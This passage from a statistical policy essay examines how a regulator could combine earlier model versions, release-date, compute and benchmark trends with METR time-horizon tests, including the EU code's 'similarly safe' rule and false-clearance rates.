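*M* is the variance of the prior just before the new test, which is the variance left over from the previous estimate plus *q*². Engineers call this calculation a Kalman filter. Over successive versions *M* settles at a constant value, because each test removes as much uncertainty as the next release adds:

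$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(q^2 + \sqrt{q^4 + 4q^2s^2}\right)$$

With a test error of 0.54 and an illustrative change of 0.5 doublings per version, *M* is 0.42 and *K* is 0.59. The posterior standard error is *s*√*K*, or about 0.42 doublings, which is 23% smaller than the error from the test alone. The filter gets close to this value by the third version.

Suppose a line's horizon has been 2 hours for some time, and a new version's true horizon is 16 hours, three doublings higher. If the test measures exactly 16 hours, the filter raises its estimate by 59% of the gain, or about 1.8 doublings, to 6.8 hours. This is too low by a factor of about 2.3, and the 95% interval, from 3.9 to 12 hours, excludes the true value. If later versions also have 16-hour horizons and each test measures them correctly, the filter's estimate rises to 11.3 hours for the next version and 13.9 for the one after.

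The table compares the four methods. The random walk is in its steady state, and the other methods use the settings above.

| Pull towards the predecessor, in doublings | Results differ by 0.5 | Differ by 1.66 | Differ by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power prior, exponent 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Commensurate prior | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Robust mixture | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Random walk | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.22 |

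The power prior and the random walk move the new version's estimate furthest toward the old result when the two versions differ most, which is when the old result is least relevant. The regulator can avoid this in the random walk by replacing the normal distribution of changes between versions with a mixture that allows an occasional large jump.

The 23% figure also assumes that versions don't improve on average. If each version gains *g* doublings, a filter without drift settles about 0.69*g* doublings too low. With one doubling per version, its estimates would settle about 38% below the truth. The regulator could add an expected gain to the prior, but would then have to forecast progress.

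The filter also assumes that test errors are independent across versions. If versions share 70% of their error variance, the filter still gives a standard error of 0.42 doublings, but the true value is 0.54, the same as without borrowing. A filter designed for the shared error would lower the true standard error only to 0.52. Zou and Liu prove that with a common bias, an interval calculated assuming independence keeps narrowing around the wrong value.

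Even with independent errors, borrowing from a predecessor helps only if the versions are close enough. Zou and Liu give a condition for an informative prior to beat a flat one, which for a single horizon becomes

$$\delta^2 \le 2M + s^2$$

where *δ* is the distance between the prior's centre and the new version's true horizon. For the filter above, the limit is 1.07 doublings. If the new version's horizon is more than about 2.1 times the predecessor's estimate, the regulator can expect a smaller squared error from the test alone. The measured gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 is well beyond this, although test noise could account for part of it.

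A regulator might use the filter but drop the prior whenever a result looks too surprising. In the steady state, the gap between a new result and the previous estimate has a standard deviation of 0.85 doublings, so a threshold of two standard deviations is 1.69 doublings. The jump to Opus 4.5 falls just short of that, so the filter would keep the prior and report 200 minutes for a system that tested at 320. Zou and Liu had a similar problem with an all-or-nothing check, which accepted a harmful prior in their pre-specified test. A mixture that weighted the priors by the evidence was safer. A mixture also avoids a sudden change in the estimate when a result moves slightly across the threshold.

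### The *Don't Pass@k* simulation

Direct evidence on borrowing between versions of a language model is scarce. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, tried it in a simulation, using sets of biased coins in place of models. Each of the eight "original" models had 30 success probabilities, one per question, and the models' average success rates ranged from 30% to 75%. To imitate an update, they slightly changed the distribution that a model's probabilities came from and drew new ones. They repeated this 50,000 times and tested how well a limited number of trials could recover the true ranking of the updated models.

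Hariri and colleagues added the results of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 trials of the original model, as a prior, to those of the updated one. This works like a power prior. If 80 old trials are on record, using 8 of them corresponds roughly to an exponent of 0.1. The old results made the ranking more accurate when there were very few new trials. But as new trials accumulated, using 16 old trials made the ranking less accurate, because the old results still had too much weight. They left practical guidelines for the amount of old data to future work.

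Each simulated update moved a model's expected success rate by at most 6.7 percentage points, not counting random variation from drawing new questions. On a success curve with a slope of 0.8, this corresponds to about half a doubling of the horizon for tasks near the horizon. A gain of three doublings would raise success on those tasks from 50% to 84%, so the simulation contains nothing like the sudden jump that makes the random walk inaccurate. Its updates were also as likely to make a model worse as better, whereas companies usually release new versions because they are improvements.

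Ranking models correctly is also easier than determining whether each one exceeds a legal limit. If every company's new model has a time horizon two doublings longer than its previous version's, and a prior based on the old versions lowers every estimate by one doubling, the ranking can still be perfect. But a regulator comparing those estimates with an 8-hour limit would be using half the true value for every model. The simulation supports a small amount of borrowing when new trials are scarce and the versions are similar, but it doesn't help a regulator determine whether they are similar.

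### When versions are comparable

Hariri and colleagues suggest also using old results to evaluate a quantized copy of a model, but they did not test this. Quantizing a model stores its weights with fewer digits so that it takes less computing power to run. The copy has had no further training, so a large gain in ability is unlikely and a small loss is more plausible. Of the changes a regulator is likely to see, quantization best justifies a tight prior. The comparison should still use the same testing conditions, because an operator might use the saved computing power for longer runs.

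Hariri and colleagues also list fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on selected data, as a candidate for borrowing, but it is harder to judge. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities, even with modest data and compute. The post gives no measurements, so the size of these changes in doublings is unknown. Still, it gives a regulator reason not to assume that a modification has a small effect because it used little data and compute.

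A successor from a new training run may share only a company and a product name with its predecessor. Some methods and data probably carry over, but the old horizon mostly indicates how strong the company's models were at an earlier date, so a prior for the new model is close to a trend prior.

The tested system can also change while the model's weights and name stay the same. A better scaffold can lengthen the horizon, and so can more inference compute, which is the computation the model does on each task. The EU's voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), lists further training, additional tools and more inference compute as examples of changes that can require a developer to update its risk report.

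Legal identity is a poor guide to comparability because two versions with very different horizons can be the same model in law. According to the law firm Orrick's summary of the European guidelines, *EU Commission* (2025), further development by a model's original provider, including fine-tuning, never creates a new model. A separate threshold, one third of the original training compute, applies only to other companies that modify the model. The code avoids this problem in its own comparisons by defining "model" as a single version.

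A regulator could follow the same approach and record each result against a particular set of weights, scaffold and compute budget. It would allow for a small change in time horizon if the developer had only quantized the model, a larger change after a fine-tune, and a very large one after a new training run. If the developer would not describe what it had altered, the regulator would not borrow from the earlier result. The sizes of these allowances would have to come from tests of matched pairs of model versions, and I know of no published values for time horizons.

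### The EU rule on similar models

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already lets a developer rely on an earlier model's assessment. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and xAI has signed the safety and security chapter. That chapter reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison is made separately for each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control.

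An earlier model can serve as a reference if it meets three conditions:

- The developer released it before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer has enough information about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

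The new model must then pass a comparison with the reference model. The developer must not foresee a materially different way for the risk to arise, or know of any difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must also all be equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The code does let developers disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk, though.

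A model that passes doesn't need independent external evaluators before release, and its developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards or publish a summary of the model's risk report. If the model passes for every identified risk, the developer also no longer has to update the report at least every six months. The developer must still assess the model itself and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

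*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and uses the safety case for Opus to cover Sonnet. This is the easiest case to defend, because the reference model, Opus, is the stronger one. Using an older version as the reference for its successor is riskier, since the successor will usually be stronger.

Unlike the four statistical methods, the rule carries over a conclusion about safety, and only if new tests show no meaningful gain. A jump of three doublings should raise the benchmark scores, so the earlier conclusion could not be reused for the new model, whereas a random walk would understate the jump.

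Suppose a regulator applied the rule to time horizons and accepted any increase that was not statistically significant. With independent errors of 0.54 doublings, a new version could test at 2.8 times the reference model's horizon and still fall within the 95% margin. An increase that large can't be what "negligible" means. The code also calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error, so uncertainty should make it harder to qualify. Developers using a horizon test would then have to show that any gain is small. Current intervals are too wide to show that a gain is below, say, 10%, which may be a reason to use benchmarks with many short questions instead.

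If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or to complete the duties it had skipped for the newer model. The newer model could therefore go without outside evaluation for six months after the justification for skipping it has failed.

### Chains of small steps

If each version could serve as the reference for the next, a developer might reach nearly twice the original horizon without an external evaluation. Seven successive gains of 10% multiply a horizon by 1.95, and a model that starts at 5 hours would pass an 8-hour limit on the fifth gain. No single comparison would reveal a 10% gain, because it is only 0.14 doublings, about a quarter of one test's standard error.

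The code's wording makes such a chain difficult but doesn't clearly forbid it. A reference model released after July 2025 must have gone through the full risk assessment. The clause on losing similarly safe status mentions "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment, which implies that a model with exemptions hasn't gone through all of it. On this reading, a similarly safe model can't become a reference until its developer completes the missing parts, so the chain stops after one link.

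A developer could answer that the exemptions are part of the assessment procedure, so a model that uses them properly has completed the procedure. The requirement for external evaluators, for example, contains its own exception for similarly safe models. The code does not explicitly require a reference model to have qualified without relying on another reference, and developers compare a new model only with its immediate reference, not with the first model in the line. However, the code is meant to be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which favours the stricter reading. The AI Office would also see the developer's justification for each comparison and could object.

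It is unclear whether the AI Office has settled the question. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a meeting between the office and the signatories on 17 July 2026. The safety topics it reports were monitoring after release and clauses that let a company respond to less cautious competitors. It does not mention similarly safe models.

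A rule for time horizons could prevent chains by requiring a comparison between each version and the last one that had a full independent test. Seven successive gains of 10% add up to 0.96 doublings. If the versions share 70% of their error variance, this total is 2.3 times the standard error of the difference, so a direct comparison would probably detect it. If their errors are independent, it is only 1.3 times the standard error, and the regulator would also need to cap the number of versions or the time between full tests.

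## Predicting a horizon from release date, compute and other benchmarks

When a successor is trained from scratch, its predecessor's horizon is little more than one point on a trend, and a regulator could use the whole trend instead. A trend prior is centred on the horizon predicted from the system's release date, training compute or scores on other benchmarks.

### Building the prior

The regulator first chooses a predictor, *x*. Release dates are public. Training compute is closer to a cause of ability, but companies often keep it secret. Benchmark scores are evidence about the system itself. All three have risen together for years, so they provide largely the same information. If the regulator treated the three resulting priors as independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.64 doublings, the combined standard deviation would be 0.37 doublings and the regulator would be far too confident.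 Putting the predictors into a single regression avoids this error.

The next step is to fit a line to earlier models, with *h<sub>i</sub>* the measured horizon of model *i*:

$$\log_2 h_i = a + b\,x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The fit should include only horizons published before the new system's test, so it can leave out quite recent models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, but METR did not add its horizon until 3 February 2026. METR also skips some models. In May 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a horizon.

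The line then predicts *a* + *b x*<sub>new</sub> for the new system. The prior's variance has to cover both the scatter of individual models and the uncertainty of the line:

$$\text{prior variance} = \tau^2 + \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_{\text{new}}-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\right), \qquad \tau^2 = \sigma^2 - s^2$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured horizons around the line, *s* is their typical test error, and *τ* is the scatter of the true horizons. The term in brackets is the uncertainty of the line, which grows as the new system gets further from the earlier ones.

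Suppose, with invented figures, that ten models came out at even intervals over two years, with an observed scatter of 0.7 doublings and a test error of 0.5. The true scatter is then 0.49. The prior's standard deviation is 0.67 doublings for a system released two months after the last of the ten, and 0.88 for one released a year after. A common mistake is to leave out the true scatter and use only the uncertainty of the line, which is 0.46 doublings at two months. That uncertainty shrinks as more models come out, but the true scatter remains, because data from earlier models cannot be used to predict how far the next one will land from the trend.

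Even this formula is somewhat optimistic, because it leaves out any error that the earlier horizons share with the new test.

### The frontier's trend and the developer's own

METR's published trend describes the frontier. METR counted 11 of the 14 models it re-estimated in January 2026 as state of the art, and it had left out some older models because they were far from the frontier at release. The line through these models therefore predicts the next record time horizon. It is little help in predicting the horizon of a model built to be small or cheap, and the scatter around it understates how much such models vary, because the weak ones are missing from the data.

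For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, has a capability score of 1.66 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines results from 38 benchmarks into one score per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month earlier, scored 1.81, and GPT-4, released 16 months before GPT-4o mini, scored 1.60. GPT-4o mini's expected horizon, using the paper's conversion from scores to horizons, is 0.8 doublings shorter than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

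A frontier prior can push the upper end of a small model's 95% interval above a regulatory limit. Suppose a small model tests at 3 hours, with the usual standard error of 0.54 doublings. From the test alone, the upper end of the interval is 6.2 hours, below an 8-hour limit. If the regulator adds a frontier prior centred on 12 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.64 doublings, the estimate rises to 5.3 hours and the upper end to 9.3 hours.

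The developer's own trend seems more relevant, but it usually has too few points. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet 87 days before Opus 4, and METR's January horizons for them are 60 and 101 minutes. At the same growth rate, the horizon would reach about 307 minutes after another 186 days, when Opus 4.5 was released. METR measured 320. The close match is mostly luck, because extrapolating multiplies the test errors. The prediction has a standard error of about 1.6 doublings if those errors are independent, and about 0.9 if the models share 70% of the error variance. A sensible compromise is to pool the growth rates partially, which keeps a developer's estimated rate close to the industry's when few of its models have been measured and moves it closer to the developer's own trend as more are measured.

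### Release date and the shape of the trend

A straight line on a logarithmic scale implies a constant doubling time, but other shapes fit about as well. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss compared a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve that levels off. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss treated as a tie. The forecasts were very different:

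| Trend in ability | Horizon reaches one month | 95% interval | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from its prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

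A regulator rarely needs a forecast two years ahead, and the trend shapes differ much less over a few months, though the choice of shape still matters somewhat. Moss's straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, so it is about 2.3 doublings below the quadratic when the quadratic reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027.

A break in the trend has a more immediate effect, because it determines which earlier models are relevant to predicting the next one. Moss had wanted to try a line with a break but skipped it to save computing time. A reader of the post later fitted one and found a break in early 2024, after which the line was nearly eight times as steep. In a weighted combination of the broken and straight lines, the broken line got 64% of the weight. The reader called this "a lean, not a clear win", since both fitted almost equally well.

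The size of that break probably depends on very few early models. In METR's January table, the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 have horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, so the trend before the break is almost flat. On METR's original suite, the same two versions had horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes.

Other analysts also found an acceleration but disagree about its date and size. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, dates the acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024 and estimates it at 40%. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, half the original seven months. It also cautions that METR's tasks are mostly coding, which companies have concentrated on.

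Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) contains the test most like a regulator's task. Its analysts fitted eight curves to early data, predicted results for models released in the next six months, then added one observation and repeated this. Across METR's horizons and two other measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the analysts could not settle on a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best.

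Some of the acceleration may come from METR's tasks. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the period of the supposed break, the horizons of leading models passed through the range of 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult than shorter ones. Horizons would have risen quickly in that range even if ability grew steadily, so a regulator shouldn't extrapolate the rapid rise to models with horizons of several hours. The tasks are unlikely to explain all of the acceleration, though, because growth in Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, which doesn't use human times, sped up by 90% in April 2024.

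### Training compute

A trend in time can't show what would happen if companies stopped increasing their spending. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that can. The horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by *A*, the efficiency of the algorithms, and companies improve their algorithms by running experiments, which use compute *E*:

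$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\kappa}E^{\lambda}$$

The constant *λ* describes the returns to experiments, and *κ* how much harder new ideas become to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing at *λ*/*κ* times that rate. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and in this model that is possible only if *F* is a power law:

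$$\log Y = \alpha + \gamma\log A + \gamma\log C$$

If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the horizon's.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with much the same algorithms, so the effect of compute should appear as a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, a common slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups. Adjusting for some models having too little training data for their size raised this to 94.9%.

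This is decent support for a power law, but it comes from only two families. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. They ran METR's task suite only on the Llama models, and less carefully than METR usually does. The points also level off slightly at the top, where a regulator's cases would fall.

They estimate *γ* at 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same. They estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval equivalent to 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Over the 186 days between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, better algorithms alone would therefore add 0.4 doublings to the horizon, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 1.2. A regulator who knew a model's training compute exactly would still face this uncertainty, as well as the scatter of individual models.

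The regulator usually wouldn't know the compute exactly. If an outside estimate has a standard error of a factor of three, it adds an error of 0.72 doublings to the predicted horizon. Combining this with a scatter of 0.5 gives the prior a standard deviation of 0.88, much wider than the test's. A regulator who can't require disclosure would do better to use the release date. Companies might disclose compute only when it lowers the prediction, so the regulator shouldn't let them choose which of the two predictors is used.

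Training compute can also rank two models in the wrong order. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out five months earlier. But GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale of Ho and colleagues and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, which their conversion translates into a horizon nearly eight times as long for GPT-5. Even if both models had used the same compute, the power law would predict that gap only if GPT-5's algorithms were about 95 times as efficient. Algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year gives a factor of only 1.7 in five months. The most likely reason for the gap is that GPT-5 was a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 was not. Reasoning models do more computation on each task, and the compute model has no term for this.

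The model is more useful for showing how the date trend could go wrong. OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028, which moves Whitfill and colleagues' forecast for a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. If such a slowdown happens, a prior based on release dates will be too high until the data include enough slower years. The model assumes that compute limits algorithmic progress, so it excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more hardware. If they did, the date trend would be too low.

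### Other benchmarks

Scores on other benchmarks are the only one of these predictors that comes from testing the system itself. Ho and colleagues' method is a relative of the item response models described earlier, with whole benchmarks in place of tasks:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \text{horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

*C<sub>m</sub>* is the capability of model *m*, and *D<sub>b</sub>* and *α<sub>b</sub>* are the difficulty and discrimination of benchmark *b*. They fitted the first formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models, without using dates, compute or task lengths. They then fitted the second formula to about 60% of the models with METR horizons and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variance in log horizons.

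Most single benchmarks did worse. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, explained 75% of the variance, and the median across 18 benchmarks was 62%. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, although one might expect this coding benchmark to resemble METR's tasks.

Ho and colleagues picked the 60% at random, however, so later models could help to predict earlier ones. A regulator can't do that. An R² of 85% is also less impressive than it sounds when horizons range from seconds to hours, because getting the order of magnitude right is enough to explain most of the variance. Applying the formula to individual models and comparing the results with METR's original 2025 measurements shows the errors more clearly:

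| Model | Capability score | Predicted horizon | METR's measurement | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 min | 5 min | −0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 86 min | −1.0 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min | +0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 min | 109 min | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min | +0.4 |

The root-mean-square error is 0.55 doublings, part of which is error in METR's own measurements. Both Claude predictions are too low. Ho and colleagues noticed that Claude models tend to beat their predicted scores on coding and fall short on tasks with images, while Google's Gemini models show the reverse. A single capability number averages over these differences, but METR's suite is mostly software work. A regulator could add an adjustment for each developer, estimated from its past models, but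 would need to revise it as companies change what they train for.

Epoch AI publishes an updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon, according to Epoch AI. The scores are also uncertain, and Gemini 3 Pro's 90% interval of 151.5 to 158.4 adds a standard error of about 0.4 doublings to any horizon predicted from its score.

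Growth rates of time horizons transfer between benchmarks better than the horizons' lengths do. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to the WeirdML benchmark and finds a doubling time of about five months, similar to METR's. But it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, about three times METR's figure, and GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, about four times METR's. A horizon measured on one suite can't serve as a prior for another until someone has calibrated the two suites using models that attempted both.

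### How such forecasts have fared

Forecasters have published several predictions that can be checked against METR's measurements. In December 2025, Epoch AI predicted three horizons from its index, according to the news site Aigazine. The relationship it used had an R² of 0.92. In February 2026, another forecaster predicted horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex by adding four newer benchmarks to the index, fitting a line to eight models from 2025, and adjusting the results by judgement. The table shows METR's measurements as corrected in March 2026.

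| Model | Forecast | Measured | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 h | 3.7 h | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 h | 5.9 h | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 h | 4.9 h | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.25 h | 5.8 h | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.7 h | 12 h | −0.5 |

The typical error is 0.64 doublings, so forecasts like these are about as informative as a somewhat noisier version of METR's test. They were poor at ranking models of similar strength. Epoch AI forecast that Gemini 3 Pro would have the longest horizon of its three models, but it had the shortest when measured. The February forecaster predicted nearly equal horizons for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, while METR measured a horizon for Opus 4.6 twice as long as GPT-5.3-Codex's. The forecaster's Twitter followers did slightly worse, with average predictions of 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

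Five forecasts are too few to judge a method, particularly when the measurements are so uncertain. Aigazine reported METR's first figures as about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours, and about 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. Against those figures, the forecast looks worse for Opus 4.6 and better for GPT-5.3-Codex. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 on private tasks alone, and the forecast is too high by that measure.

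The February forecasts for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex also changed for reasons unrelated to either model. The forecaster's first fit put Opus 4.6 far ahead, largely because of its high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic had selected favorable scores to publish, and lowered the prediction. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of results. Its very high score on ARC-AGI-2 made those puzzles look easier, and the refitted index moved GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. METR's measurements supported the original order, with Opus 4.6 ahead.

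Anthropic's internal version of the index shows the same sensitivity. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, fits horizons to that index with an R² above 0.99. It predicts 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic then recalculated the index with 11 evaluations instead of 25, and the predictions for the same models dropped to 15.4 and 33.8 hours, according to the follow-up, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*.

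METR's suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so only the 80% horizon could be used to test the prediction. The original prediction for Mythos Preview was 5.5 hours and METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes, a miss of 0.8 doublings. The consultant points out that METR had tested an earlier version than the one Anthropic scored, and that the UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two on some cybersecurity tests, so the miss may not reflect the method's accuracy. A regulator would have to ensure that the benchmark scores and the horizon test come from the same version, fix the list of benchmarks in advance, and freeze the index before the new system's test. Running the benchmarks independently would also stop developers from choosing which scores count.

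### Three trends for Claude Opus 4.5

METR's January release gives three doubling times for the frontier: 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Suppose a regulator had used each to build a prior for Opus 4.5, starting from Opus 4's horizon of 101 minutes and extending it by 186 days. The prior needs to allow for Opus 4's test error of 0.40 doublings and for the scatter of individual models, assumed here to be 0.5. Together they give a standard deviation of 0.64. Combining each prior with the measured 320 minutes gives:

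| Doubling time | Predicted horizon | Posterior centre | 95% interval | Chance of 8 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | – | 320 min | 155–665 min | 14% |
| 196 days | 195 min | 261 min | 149–455 min | 2% |
| 131 days | 270 min | 298 min | 171–521 min | 5% |
| 89 days | 430 min | 362 min | 207–631 min | 16% |

This calculation illustrates sensitivity but is not a valid procedure, because METR included Opus 4.5 when it fitted the three trends. A valid prior would use only earlier models.

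All three priors narrow the interval by 23%, measured in doublings, but only the one based on the slowest trend brings the interval's upper end below the 480-minute limit. The prior based on the fastest trend slightly raises the chance that Opus 4.5 is over the limit.

The system is cleared only if the doubling time is at least about 164 days. METR's estimate for models since 2023 was 165 days on its original suite, which would put the upper end at 479 minutes and clear the system by one minute. The estimate of 131 days on the new suite would not clear it. Statistical uncertainty within one period matters less. METR's interval for the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days, which gives predictions from 337 down to 225 minutes, a much smaller spread than between the three periods.

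The prediction also depends on the starting model. OpenAI's o3 came out five weeks before Opus 4 and had a longer horizon, 121 minutes. Extending o3's horizon with the 131-day doubling time predicts 392 minutes for Opus 4.5 and raises the upper end of its range from 521 to about 605 minutes. A regulator with no good reason to prefer one period's trend could weight all three equally and add the spread of their predictions to the prior's variance. Starting from Opus 4, the upper end would then be about 560 minutes, and the range for Opus 4.5 would still include the limit.

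## What borrowing does to the rate of wrong classifications

Of the three trend priors, only the one based on the slowest trend would lead a regulator to clear Opus 4.5. Nobody knows the system's true horizon, so nobody can say whether clearing it would be a mistake. But a regulator can calculate how often a rule would misclassify systems over many tests, and borrowing can change that rate a lot.

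Suppose a regulator clears a system if the upper end of its 95% interval is below the 8-hour limit, and restricts it otherwise. The regulator can then err by clearing a system whose true horizon is at or above the limit (a false clearance) or by restricting one whose true horizon is below it.

### Two guarantees

An interval can come with either of two guarantees. The first is strict error control, which means that if a system's true horizon is at or above the limit, the regulator will clear it at most 2.5% of the time, whatever anyone believed about it beforehand. An interval calculated from the test alone gives this guarantee if its standard error is right.

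Accuracy on average means that at most 2.5% of the systems the regulator clears are truly at or above the limit. A posterior guarantees this if the true horizons of the tested systems are distributed as the prior describes. It doesn't guarantee an error rate at any particular true horizon. *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs"* (Friede and Röver, 2026) explains that intervals based on an informative prior generally don't achieve their stated coverage for a fixed true value. The stated coverage holds only on average over the prior.

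A narrower interval can be accurate on average but still violate strict error control. The slowest trend's prior is centred on 195 minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.64 doublings. If this prior is right, only about 2% of systems have horizons above the 8-hour limit. The regulator clears 84% of systems, and only about 0.3% of those are over the limit. But it clears 20% of systems exactly at the limit, eight times the rate that strict error control allows. These errors hardly affect the average because such systems are rare under the prior.

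If true horizons followed the fastest trend instead and the regulator kept using the slow prior, about 8% of the systems it cleared would be over the limit, and both guarantees would fail.

### False clearances under the three trends

Let *L* be the limit, *m* the centre of the prior and *τ* its standard deviation, all on the doubling scale. The test gives an estimate *x* with standard error *s*. The regulator clears the system if the posterior mean plus 1.96 posterior standard deviations is below *L*. Substituting the weighted average from the first section and rearranging gives

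$$\frac{L-x}{s} > 1.96\sqrt{1+\frac{s^2}{\tau^2}} - \frac{(L-m)\,s}{\tau^2}$$

For a system exactly at the limit, the left side is a standard normal variable, so the probability of clearing it is

$$P(\text{false clearance}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(L-m)\,s}{\tau^2} - 1.96\sqrt{1+\frac{s^2}{\tau^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, derive the same condition for a clinical trial, with the signs reversed because a drug has to score above a threshold.

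With the slowest trend, the prior's centre is log₂(480/195) = 1.30 doublings below the limit. The first term is 1.30 × 0.54 / 0.64² = 1.71 and the second is 1.96 × 1.31 = 2.56, so the probability is Φ(−0.85), or 20%. With no prior, *τ* is infinite and the probability is Φ(−1.96), or 2.5%.

The table also shows how often the regulator would restrict a system with a true horizon of 4 hours. Adding (*L* − *θ*)/*s* inside the brackets, where *θ* is the system's true horizon, and subtracting the result from one gives this rate.

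| Prior (doubling time) | Regulator clears any system that tests below | False clearance, true horizon 8 hours | Wrongful restriction, true horizon 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230 min | 2.5% | 54% |
| 196 days | 349 min | 20% | 16% |
| 131 days | 277 min | 7% | 35% |
| 89 days | 199 min | 1% | 69% |

A prior narrows the interval, which makes clearance easier, and pulls the estimate towards the prior's centre, which can make clearance easier or harder. For a prior of this width, the two effects on the false clearance rate cancel when the centre is at about 5.8 hours. Any trend that starts from Opus 4's horizon and has a doubling time longer than about 104 days puts the centre below that point, which raises the false clearance rate above 2.5%.

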